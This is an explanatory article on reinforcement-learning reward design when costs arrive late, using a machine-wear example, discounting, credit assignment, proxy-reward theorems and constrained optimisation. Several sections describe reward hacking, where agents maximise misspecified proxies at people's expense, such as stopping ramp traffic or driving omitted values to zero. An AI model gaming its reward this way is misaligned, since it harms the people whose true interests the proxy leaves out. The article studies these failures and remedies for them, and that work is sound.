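# Reward design when the costs of actions appear only long after they are taken

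## Late costs, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action, and training shifts it towards the actions that bring high rewards. Engineers have used the method on robots, industrial plant and board games, and more recently on language models. Reward design is the job of choosing the rewards. It is hard partly because an action can bring a high reward at once and do its damage much later, after the agent has taken hundreds of other actions and perhaps after the people in charge have stopped watching. Delayed damage of this kind is called a late cost.

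### The basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides time into steps. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will, then returns a reward (a single number) and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

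The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, a condition that matters a good deal for late costs. A set-up that meets it is a Markov decision process, the model behind most of the theory. The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. Searching brings a reward of 1 for each can collected but drains the battery. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Without the charge level in its state, the robot could not tell a safe search from a risky one.

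The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards from now on, usually with less weight on the later ones. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The return is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

so a reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k$. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, the discount factor does two jobs. It keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, and it puts more weight on what comes soon. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent is myopic and only the immediate reward counts.

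The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes a state that always yields a low reward but has a high value because good states regularly follow it, and adds that the reverse can also happen. Late costs produce the reverse case, in which the immediate reward is high but the value is low.

### The machine example

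Take a machine that an agent can run hard or gently. A hard run earns 2 more than a gentle one on the spot. It also brings its own repair bill of 5, which falls due $d$ steps later. Let $h_t$ be 1 if the run at step $t$ is hard and 0 if it is gentle, and let $g$ be what a gentle run earns. The true reward, the one that expresses what the machine's owners value, is

$$r_t = g + 2h_t - 5h_{t-d}.$$

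Every hard run loses 3 on balance, so the owners want the machine run gently. An agent that maximises the return weighs the bill by its distance, however, and for that agent a hard run in place of a gentle one is worth

$$2 - 5\gamma^d.$$

With a delay of 10 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to −2.52, and the agent and the owners agree.

Operators of real machines face the same choice. Drent, Drent and Arts (2023), in *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems*, give wind turbines, cutting tools and conveyor belts as examples. A wind turbine's gearbox and generator wear faster at higher speeds. Running such machines more slowly reduces wear but also revenue, and the maintenance cost is incurred on a date fixed well in advance. An hour of unplanned downtime on the lithography equipment that chip makers use can cost up to 72,000 euros.

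### Four ways the bill can fail to count

The simplest failure is to leave the repair bill out of the reward. An engineer who scores the agent on output alone trains it on a proxy reward, $g + 2h_t$, under which a hard run is worth 2 extra whatever the delay or discount factor. Murphy calls the wider problem reward hacking, where the agent maximises a misspecified reward and the result is not what the user wanted. Sutton and Barto stress that the reward defines the task, so an agent that ignores the repair bill here has correctly learned the task it was given.

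Discounting can also shrink a delayed loss that the reward does include. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 10 steps, the loss has a weight of about 0.35, so a loss of 5 counts as 1.74 and the hard run comes out ahead by 0.26. An agent with perfect knowledge of the machine would still run it hard. The delay beyond which hard running wins depends on $\gamma$. If training episodes end before the loss occurs, its weight is zero.

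With $\gamma$ back at 0.99, gentle running has the higher return, but the agent has to learn this from misleading experience. If it begins by choosing at random, running hard half the time, an average bill of 2.5 lands on every step, whatever it does on that step. A crude learner that compares actions by the reward on the same step will find that hard runs earn $g - 0.5$ and gentle ones $g - 2.5$, and it will shift towards hard running. Once it runs hard all the time, it collects $g - 3$ a step, and an occasional gentle run looks worse, at $g - 5$. Running gently all the time would have earned it a steady $g$. Working out which earlier action caused a later reward or penalty is called the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and consider it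 unsolved, since most decision problems give feedback late and with little sign of what caused it.

The last failure arises when the reward comes from a person's judgement. A supervisor watches one shift in which the machine is run hard and another in which it is run gently. The supervisor marks the hard shift higher because it produced more goods and no repair bill has arrived yet. An agent trained on such marks (foresight ratings) learns to run the machine hard, just as it would if a reward formula left out the bill, but the designer faces a different problem. The supervisor cares about repair bills and would have taken 5 off the mark had the bill arrived. Stating the owners' values more carefully would not help, because the supervisor already shares them and lacks only the information.

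Some rough bookkeeping shows why a remedy for one failure can leave the others as they were. Let $w$ be the share of the bill that gets into the reward, by formula or by rating, and let $c$ be the share of it that the learner traces back to the hard run. The agent then learns to treat a hard run as worth about

$$2 - 5\,w\,c\,\gamma^d$$

and switches to gentle running only if the product $w c \gamma^d$ is above 0.4. Writing the bill into the reward formula lifts $w$ from 0 to 1, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps the product is still no more than 0.35. Raising $\gamma$ does nothing while $w$ is zero. Better credit assignment under heavy discounting just brings the agent sooner to the conclusion that hard running pays. If the supervisor waits for the bill before giving a mark, $w$ goes up, but a mark handed out ten steps late still has to find its way back to the right run.

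Some remedies address two factors at once. Deducting the full cost of 5 at the time of the hard run deals with both discounting and tracing, but it requires someone to know the cost in advance, and the supervisor did not.

The agent's recorded reward also differs between these failures. When the reward formula omits the delayed cost, or the supervisor rates too early, the recorded reward looks excellent while the owners lose 3 on every run. When the cause is discounting or poor tracing of costs to actions, the delayed costs appear in the recorded reward, which drops after the first $d$ steps. A designer who sees this drop can calculate $2 - 5\gamma^d$ by hand. If the result is positive, the agent is doing what its objective rewards, and more training will not change its behavior.

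### Late costs and other delays

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, distinguished three kinds of delay. Researchers still use their definitions, and *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), on systems with several agents, adopts them unchanged. Under an observation delay, the agent sees an old state, so the machine's wear gauge shows the wear of $k$ steps ago. Under an action delay, the agent's choice takes effect late, so the machine keeps running hard for $k$ steps after the agent switches it to gentle. Under a cost delay, the agent sees and acts on time, but the cost of its action arrives later, as the repair bill does.

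Observation and action delays break the condition on the state, because what the agent sees now is no longer enough to predict what happens next. The usual repair is to add recent history to the state, which enlarges the input and slows learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) describes this repair as the foundation for the other methods. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral thesis, proves that the best return the agent can reach still falls as the delay grows, unless the environment has no randomness. Late bills, by contrast, don't reduce what the agent can achieve. The gently run machine earns $g$ a step whether bills arrive after three steps or three hundred.

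The thesis distinguishes two uses of "delayed reward". The first is a sparse reward, as in chess, where the designer finds it too hard to score each move and gives a single reward at the end of the game. The difficulty there is mostly exploration. In the second use, every step has a well-defined reward, but it reaches the agent late. If each reward is labelled with the step it belongs to, the delay slows learning but has little effect on the final policy. Without the label, the difficulty is credit assignment. The machine differs from chess because it gives a reward at every step, and the immediate rewards favour the wrong action.

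How a cost should be discounted also depends on whether the loss itself came late or only the bill did. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht allow costs to arrive at any stage "as long as they are discounted properly". If the part breaks $d$ steps after the hard run, the loss is weighted by $\gamma^d$. If the part broke during the run but the bill came later, the full cost of 5 should be assigned to the step of the run. A learner that instead records this cost when the bill arrives discounts it by accident.

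A late benefit is nearly equivalent to a late cost. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is better, a point Sutton and Barto set as an exercise. The cost of 5 for running hard could therefore be replaced by a reward of 5 for running gently, also delivered $d$ steps later. In practice, the two designs differ in what the agent encounters first. An agent that has not yet found a late benefit scores badly, so the designers notice and look for the reason. Murphy describes this situation in his discussion of sparse rewards, where the agent must explore deeply before it gets any feedback. By contrast, an agent that has not yet registered a late cost has found the tempting action in its first few tries, and its scores have gone up.

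### Why a late cost is no problem in principle

Suppose the reward includes the bill, the state lists which of the last $d$ runs were hard, and the agent maximises the full return with $\gamma$ close enough to 1. If the machine runs gently from now on, the value of the current state is

$$V(s_t) = \frac{g}{1-\gamma} - 5\sum_{i=1}^{d}\gamma^{\,d-i}h_{t-i}.$$

The fraction is the steady reward from gentle running. The sum is the costs still to come, each discounted by the time left until it arrives. A hard run today adds 2 to the reward and one more cost to the sum, which lowers the value of the next state by $5\gamma^{d-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 10 steps, that reduction is 4.57, or 4.52 after one step of discounting. Subtracting 4.52 from the gain of 2 gives the −2.52 from before. Looking one step ahead is therefore enough for the agent to count the whole discounted cost, ten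 steps before it arrives.

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht prove the general result that a decision process with constant or random delays can be turned into one without delays that differs only in its number of states. That number can be enormous, because a list of $d$ hard-or-gentle entries has $2^d$ versions, about a thousand for ten steps and more than a billion for thirty. For the simple machine, the best choice never depends on the list, because the costs of past actions arrive whatever the agent does next, but it does depend on the list when wear accumulates.

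Drent and colleagues solve a problem of that harder type. In their model, random shocks wear the system down, and they come more often at higher production rates. The maintenance cost at the planned date depends on how worn the system is by then. The state includes the wear and the time left, and the objective includes the maintenance cost. They prove that the best policy slows production when the system is close to failure and speeds it up as the maintenance date approaches. In their numerical studies, this policy earned on average 50% more profit than the best fixed rate. So an agent that fully accounts for a late cost will sometimes be right to run the machine hard.

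Much of this depends on what the state includes. If the simple machine's state leaves out the list of past runs, a hard run and a gentle run lead to next states that look identical and so have the same value. Many learning methods judge an action by its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Such a method then rates the hard run higher by the full 2, at any discount factor, even though the bill is in the reward. A learner that adds up the actual rewards over stretches longer than $d$ steps can still find the difference, but each of its sums also includes the bills from every other hard run nearby.

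## Costs the reward function leaves out

### The gap between proxy and true reward

Designers train agents on a proxy reward when they cannot measure or write down everything they value. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, defines the reward gap for an action $a$ in a state $s$ as the proxy reward minus the true one:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a).$$

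For the machine scored on output alone, the proxy and the owners' accounts differ by $5h_{t-d}$ at step $t$. A designer who compares the two during the first $d$ steps will find no difference, however hard the machine runs, because no bill has arrived yet.

The proxy favours hard running at any discount factor, so neither a longer horizon nor a better learner brings the proxy return into line with the true return. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and bills arriving after ten steps, running hard for ever instead of gently raises the proxy return by 200 and lowers the true return by 252. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it raises the proxy return by 2,000 and lowers the true return by 2,950.

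*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an optimiser that plans over an infinite future. Two goods draw on the same output, but the optimiser's objective counts only the first. Because the second good uses up resources without adding to the objective, the best plan cuts it to its minimum, even if people need it to survive.

An exception occurs when the omitted loss later reduces something the proxy does count. If worn machines stopped producing, a far-sighted agent scored on output might run them gently to protect that output, though it would still ignore the repair bill.

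### When valued things share resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such an omission does harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, all of which people value. Human utility $U$ and a cost function $C$ both rise with each attribute. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $i$ also has a floor $b_i$. The designer gives the AI agent a proxy utility that rises with $J < L$ of the attributes and ignores the rest. The agent then changes the world gradually, by any feasible route, until the proxy is as high as possible.

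If the agent settles in one state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the original state did not maximize the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18, and the proxy reward includes only revenue and engagement. As the system increases those two, utility can at first rise to 20. If diversity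 and well-being cannot fall below zero, the system ends with 7.07 each for revenue and engagement, zero for the other two, and a utility of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case utility eventually fell below its starting level.

Their main theorem, on how far utility can fall, assumes that for any level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

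The model does not explicitly include discounting or delayed costs. It can represent a delayed cost as an attribute that the reward function omits, such as a machine's condition, which declines while output rises.

### What the theorem depends on

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that shared resources cause the omitted attributes to fall, but that the claim of unlimited harm depends mainly on the low floor. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, with floors at zero and a resource limit of $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Utility is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$ alone, so optimisation ends at about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. If the world starts at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, although the compactness condition holds there too.

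Neth also finds the compactness condition too strict, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and a proxy can do harm even when utility has one. Neth proposes replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that any feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy must then leave utility lower than it was at the start.

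So a more practical question for designers is whether using up what the reward function omits would cost more than the proxy could gain. For the machine it would, because running hard gains 2 and the omitted cost is 5. If that cost were 1, running hard would be the right choice even with the cost included, so omitting it would do no harm.

A reward function can include everything people value and still fail if it trades those things off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both is highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. The paper proves that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. A reward that subtracts only 1 for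 a repair bill of 5 makes the same kind of mistake, and hard running still earns more reward.

### Updating the proxy at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, the first of which requires the agent to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

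In the second, a person reviews the state of the world at regular intervals and either issues a new proxy or switches the agent off. Reviews alone guarantee nothing. Between two of them an agent could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, and against such an agent the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only to put the freed resources into named ones. The person should then name the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from one more unit of resources:

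$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

For small changes, resources then move from where they do less good to where they do more. The person updates the list as the ranking shifts, and utility is sure to rise as long as the agent changes the world only slightly between updates. Combining the two remedies and naming the most and least sensitive attributes at each update leads to the best feasible state.

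Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and that anyone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding rule, which Neth finds plausible, is to stop as soon as things get worse.

That rule works slowly when costs arrive late. With a delay of ten steps, the machine's first bill arrives after ten hard runs, which have earned an extra 20 but will cost 50. Until then, a reviewer who reads only the accounts sees only gains, while one who can also read a wear gauge could have stepped in after the first run.

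### Losses after the agent's task has ended

A reward function can list a loss in full and the agent may still ignore most of it, if its task ends when the loss occurs. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent with a budget $b_t$ that grows and shrinks with its rewards but cannot go below zero:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \max(-b_{t-1},\, R(Y_t)).$$

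Here $Y_t$ is the outcome of the agent's action and $R(Y_t)$ its reward. When the budget reaches zero, the process stops. The most the agent can lose is therefore what it has left, and it in effect maximises a clipped reward:

$$\tilde R(Y,b) = \begin{cases}\max(-b,\,R(Y)) & \text{if } b>0\\ 0 & \text{if } b=0.\end{cases}$$

A trading agent can have what economists call limited liability. If its firm goes bankrupt, the agent only stops collecting rewards, while the people behind the firm may still owe its debts.

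In the paper's example, an AI assistant's budget is its user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when it runs out. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme answer, which is deeply detailed. With one round left and a budget of 10, the expected rewards are as follows.

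| Action | Outcomes | True expected reward | Clipped expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | neutral (100%) | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | satisfied (90%), dissatisfied (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | satisfied (95%), very dissatisfied (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

Clipping turns rewards of −20 and −100 both into −10, so the two bad outcomes count as equally bad. The assistant then picks the extreme answer because it leads to a bad outcome less often, even though it is the riskiest option.

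A heavier penalty for the worst outcome has no effect, because even −1,000 would be clipped to −10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer who can adjust only the rewards for outcomes can rule out the bad outcome if some safer action shares no outcomes with the risky one. The designer does this by adding a bonus to the safer action's outcomes. Asking for more detail qualifies as a safer action because it always leaves the user neutral, and here a bonus of more than 8 would be enough. But the assistant would then ask for more detail, which is worth 1, instead of giving the moderate answer, which is worth 7.

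Their other mitigation is a longer horizon. An agent with many rounds ahead loses all of its future rewards if the budget runs out, so it acts more carefully. It is sometimes too careful when the budget is low, preferring safe actions that earn little. With a large budget, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The closer two actions are in their chance of survival, the more extra rounds are needed before the agent prefers the safer one.

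These results assume a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent. As an informal check, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five language models of the time a choice between a sure \$1 and a coin flip to win or lose \$10, starting from a budget of \$1. With three rounds to play, all three reasoning models took the coin flip when they had time to think, and the other two models took the sure dollar. With ten rounds, or when told to answer quickly, the reasoning models also took the sure dollar.

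### Why the state must record the resource

The state in this model has to be the remaining budget, because the best action depends on it. On the last round, for example, the extreme answer has the higher clipped reward when the budget is below 50, and the moderate answer does when it is above 50.

Wear belongs in the state for the same reason, and leaving it out limits the designer as well as the agent. Suppose one machine is new and another is nearly worn out, but their recorded states are the same. Any reward computed from the recorded state and the agent's action will be the same for both machines when the agent takes the same action, so the designer cannot use it to penalize wear.

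The designer can still put a flat penalty on the action, which is enough when every hard run does equal damage, as in the simple version of the machine. But suppose a hard run brings the usual gain of 2 and causes repairs that cost 1 on a new machine and 9 on a worn one. The owners then want hard runs on the new machine only. A flat penalty can't achieve this, because any penalty below 2 permits hard runs on both machines and any penalty above 2 stops them on both. If the state includes a wear gauge or a count of past hard runs, the designer can make the penalty depend on wear or limit total wear.

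Rewarding the agent for having the resource is more dangerous than penalizing it for using the resource. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for being in a state that matters only as a step towards the final goal. Although this reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, the agent stays in that state for good, because reaching the goal is rewarded once and commits the agent to a long period with little reward. A bonus for keeping the machine in good condition could likewise lead the agent to leave it idle.

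### Experiments with incomplete rewards

Giving an agent better information does not make up for a cost missing from its reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an agent trained to set social distancing rules in a simulated COVID epidemic. Its proxy reward counted infections and the severity of the rules but left out their political cost. When more random testing gave the agent better information about the epidemic, the true reward, which included that cost, tended to fall slightly, with no clear change in the proxy reward.

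This was one of nine proxies that Pan and colleagues built in four simulated environments: traffic, COVID, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the errors into three types. In a misweighting error, the proxy includes the right objectives but gives them the wrong relative weights. In an ontological error, it uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In a scope error, it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

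Researchers trained agents on nine proxy rewards, each standing in for a true reward, and made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases the true reward dropped, and in four of these the drop was sudden. In the best-known case, the proxy was the average speed of all cars near a motorway junction. Agents with small networks let cars merge, but those with larger networks stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which kept the main road fast and left the drivers on the ramp stuck. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, so a designer who had checked the correlation beforehand would often have found nothing wrong.

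Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors, which compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

This evidence is only indirect for late costs. A repair bill that falls outside the measured period would be a scope error in time, but the only scope error tested was in space, with a proxy that measured speed only near the merge. The closest match to a late cost is the political cost of lockdowns.

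Later work has reused the environments and added theory and remedies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount produces valuable results, which fits the finding that Pan's smaller networks did better. Pan and colleagues treated a diabetic patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, whereas *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reverses the two.

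*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers the most relevant remedy, which is to penalise an agent when the states it visits, or its actions in them, differ from those of a reference policy known to be acceptable. Training with this penalty improved the true reward in every environment tested, while the usual penalty, which compares only actions, was hard to tune in some of them. Comparing states should help with slow damage, because an agent that runs the machine hard slightly too often looks almost normal from one action to the next, but over time it reaches levels of wear that the reference policy rarely does. The penalty can detect this only if the state includes wear. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work in the traffic and pandemic simulations, choosing the policy that does best under the worst true reward still correlated with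 the proxy.

Singha gives less weight to rewards on which human annotators, or the agent's own value estimates, disagree. In simulated tasks with artificial annotators, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that errors in the reward show up as disagreement, so it can miss a cost that every annotator has overlooked, such as a later repair bill.

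## Pricing, capping or preserving a resource

When a designer knows that an action uses up a resource, the reward can reflect that use immediately, even if the loss comes much later. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty for each unit used. A designer who doesn't know how large the penalty should be can set a limit on use and let training find the penalty. When nobody knows which resource will matter, the reward can penalise the agent for changing what it could still achieve.

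### What one more unit is worth

Suppose the machine has a part that survives only a fixed number of hard runs before the next overhaul. The extra gain from a hard run now varies evenly between 0 and 4 with demand, and the agent sees it before choosing. Let $V_n(x)$ be the most extra reward it can expect from $n$ remaining steps with $x$ hard runs left. If the gain today is $G$ and $n$ steps will follow, a hard run yields $G + V_n(x-1)$ and a gentle run yields $V_n(x)$. The hard run is better when

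$$G > V_n(x) - V_n(x-1).$$

The right-hand side is the shadow price of a hard run, the fall in the value function from having one fewer. (With discounting, the difference is multiplied by $\gamma$.) Airlines use the same rule to decide whether to sell a cheap seat now or keep it for a later customer. *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) sets out this accept-or-refuse version, in which the value is zero after departure and zero when no seats are left. With the same two conditions for the machine, and $p_n(x)$ for the price, the values follow by working backwards:

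$$V_{n+1}(x) = V_n(x) + \frac{(4-p_n(x))^2}{8}.$$

The fraction is the average of the gain minus the price, counting the difference as zero when the gain is less than the price. The resulting prices are as follows.

| Steps left after this one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price with one hard run left | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.78 | 3.44 |
| Price with two hard runs left | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.10 |

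*Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (Eren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern for airline seats, whose price rises as fewer remain and falls as departure approaches.

A fixed charge can't adjust to these changes. When one hard run is allowed over two steps, the best fixed charge is 1.33 and yields 2.37 on average. The shadow price, 2 on the first step and 0 on the second, yields 2.5. The original machine is an exception because each hard run leads to the same later cost, so the price stays at 4.52 (with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of ten steps).

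If an agent's reward is reduced by the right price as soon as it acts, the agent chooses correctly without looking ahead. The designer needs the value function to set that price, and so must already have solved the long-run problem, at least roughly. The immediate penalty must also replace the later loss, because a far-sighted agent that received both would count the damage twice.

Past sales can be used to estimate the value of keeping a seat to sell later. Eren and colleagues take the fares sold on an earlier flight from a given date onwards and sort them from high to low. If the fares were 90, 70 and 80, the first remaining seat was worth 90, the second 80 and the third 70. They train a neural network on many such lists to predict the price for any number of remaining seats and any date. In simulations, its revenue stayed within 1% of the optimum across a wide range of settings. *Assortment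 Control Unlocks the Value of Dynamic Pricing in Mixed Last-Mile Delivery* (2026) uses a learned value function to price each delivery option, because the exact function is too hard to compute. The price covers lost future revenue, lost flexibility and the higher final cost of the delivery round.

Designers also set penalties by hand for using up a resource such as a person's attention. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a trial in which an agent decided when to send people prompts to brush their teeth. Its reward was brushing quality minus a penalty for reducing the effect of later prompts. The penalty applied only when recent prompting exceeded a threshold, and part of it applied only if recent brushing was also good.

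### Settling up when the task ends

If an agent is charged for bills only as they arrive, it avoids any that are still outstanding when the task ends. If the machine's task lasts 30 steps and bills take ten to arrive, those are the bills from the last ten runs. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 will therefore run the machine gently for 20 steps and hard for the last ten, earning an extra 20 and leaving bills of 50. A final charge for the unpaid bills corrects this, and it is the same discounted sum that the value function of a gently run machine subtracts. *A Concave Value Function Extension for the Dynamic Programming Approach* (2019) does the equivalent for home delivery by setting the value at the end of the booking period to minus the cost of delivering all accepted orders. The final charge also affects earlier choices. In *Mean Field Games in Dynamic Ticket Pricing with Overselling and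 Cancellations* (2026), a final penalty for overselling makes each additional sale more expensive beforehand. If the penalty rises steeply enough, it discourages deep overselling without a hard limit.

To charge an agent for the delayed costs of its actions, the designer has to know which costs are still outstanding. *Optimal Exploitation of a Resource with Stochastic Population Dynamics and Delayed Renewal* (2018) studies a manager who harvests a resource and orders its renewal, which takes effect after a delay. The value function depends on the pending orders as well as the current stock. The charge must also be able to make the agent's total reward negative, or limited liability will cancel part of it.

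Unused resources need to earn a reward for the same reason. An agent that runs a reservoir and gets no reward for leftover water will empty it before the planning period ends. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) values the remaining water at the energy it holds times the average electricity price. Water in the upper of two reservoirs is worth more because it can generate power again at the lower one.

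Sometimes training stops only to reset the simulator, although the task would continue. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat such a cut-off as a true ending, which gives the last state a value of zero. The fix is to use the estimated value of the last state instead. For a worn machine that estimate is low, provided the state includes the wear.

### A cap and the price it implies

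A designer may know how much use is acceptable without knowing what a unit is worth. The standard model for this case is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman formally defined in 1999. Each step returns a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward. In the form used by Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

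$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le B,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected discounted sums of rewards and costs and $B$ is the cap. The Lagrangian combines the two:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - B\bigr).$$

For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the term $\lambda B$ is constant, so the agent maximises a reward of $r_t - \lambda c_t$. The multiplier is the amount of reward deducted per unit of cost. Training raises it when the agent exceeds the cap and lowers it, but never below zero, when the agent stays under the cap.

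Take the machine again, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 4, but now allow hard runs on a quarter of all steps over an unlimited period. At a price of $\lambda$ the agent runs hard whenever the gain is above $\lambda$, which happens on a share $1 - \lambda/4$ of steps. Suppose each update adds the excess over the cap to the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{4}\right) - \frac14.$$

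The price rises from zero to 0.75, then 1.31, and reaches 2.83 after ten updates. It settles at 3, where exactly a quarter of the gains are higher. The agent then earns an average of 3.5 on each hard run, or 0.875 per step. Raising the cap from 25% to 26% of steps would allow runs that gain just under 3 and add about 0.03 per step, so the multiplier is also the shadow price. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) credits the general result to Leonid Kantorovich. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies it to a question-answering system with budgets for text and waiting time, where each multiplier shows how much a slightly larger budget would improve accuracy.

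A single price is enough here because the cap covers a long-run average, so hard runs never become scarcer. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of when language models should decline to answer, likewise proves that a shared budget of unnecessary refusals is equivalent to a constant price on each one. When scarcity changes, the price has to change with it. *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) updates separate prices for memory and processing capacity on each device, and weighs each incoming request against the resources it would use.

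A designer who sets a cap still has to judge how much the wear costs. A cap of one quarter is right only if the wear from a hard run costs 3. If it costs 2, the machine should run hard half the time, and the cap loses 0.125 per step. It also matters what the cap counts. $J_c$ is usually discounted, so a cap on repair bills gives late bills less weight, whereas a cap on wear counts the damage when it happens.

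Finding the multiplier can also be hard. Yu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero whenever the cost is under the cap and the maximum allowed whenever it is over. Updating the multiplier gradually softens this jump, but the multiplier can then swing back and forth as the policy reacts. This can happen with the original machine because every hard run gains exactly 2. The agent always runs hard at a price of 1.9 and never does at 2.1, and no price holds hard runs to a quarter.

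Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the policy the designer wants. They add the multiplier to the state, so that the agent learns how to act at every value of the multiplier, and keep updating it while the agent works. In the machine example, the multiplier would hover around 2, and hard and gentle spells would alternate in the right proportion. Yu and colleagues instead make the multiplier respond smoothly and let it rise before the average cost reaches the cap. On HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees through a first-person camera, their method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping its average cost within the budget.

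### Predicting the cost still to come

The agent needs some estimate of future cost if a price or cap is to affect what it does today. A safety critic is a learned value function for costs. It estimates $Q_c(s,a)$, the total discounted cost to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training pulls each estimate towards

$$c_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr],$$

the cost just observed plus the estimate for the next step. As with any value function, this works for the machine only if the state lists its recent runs.

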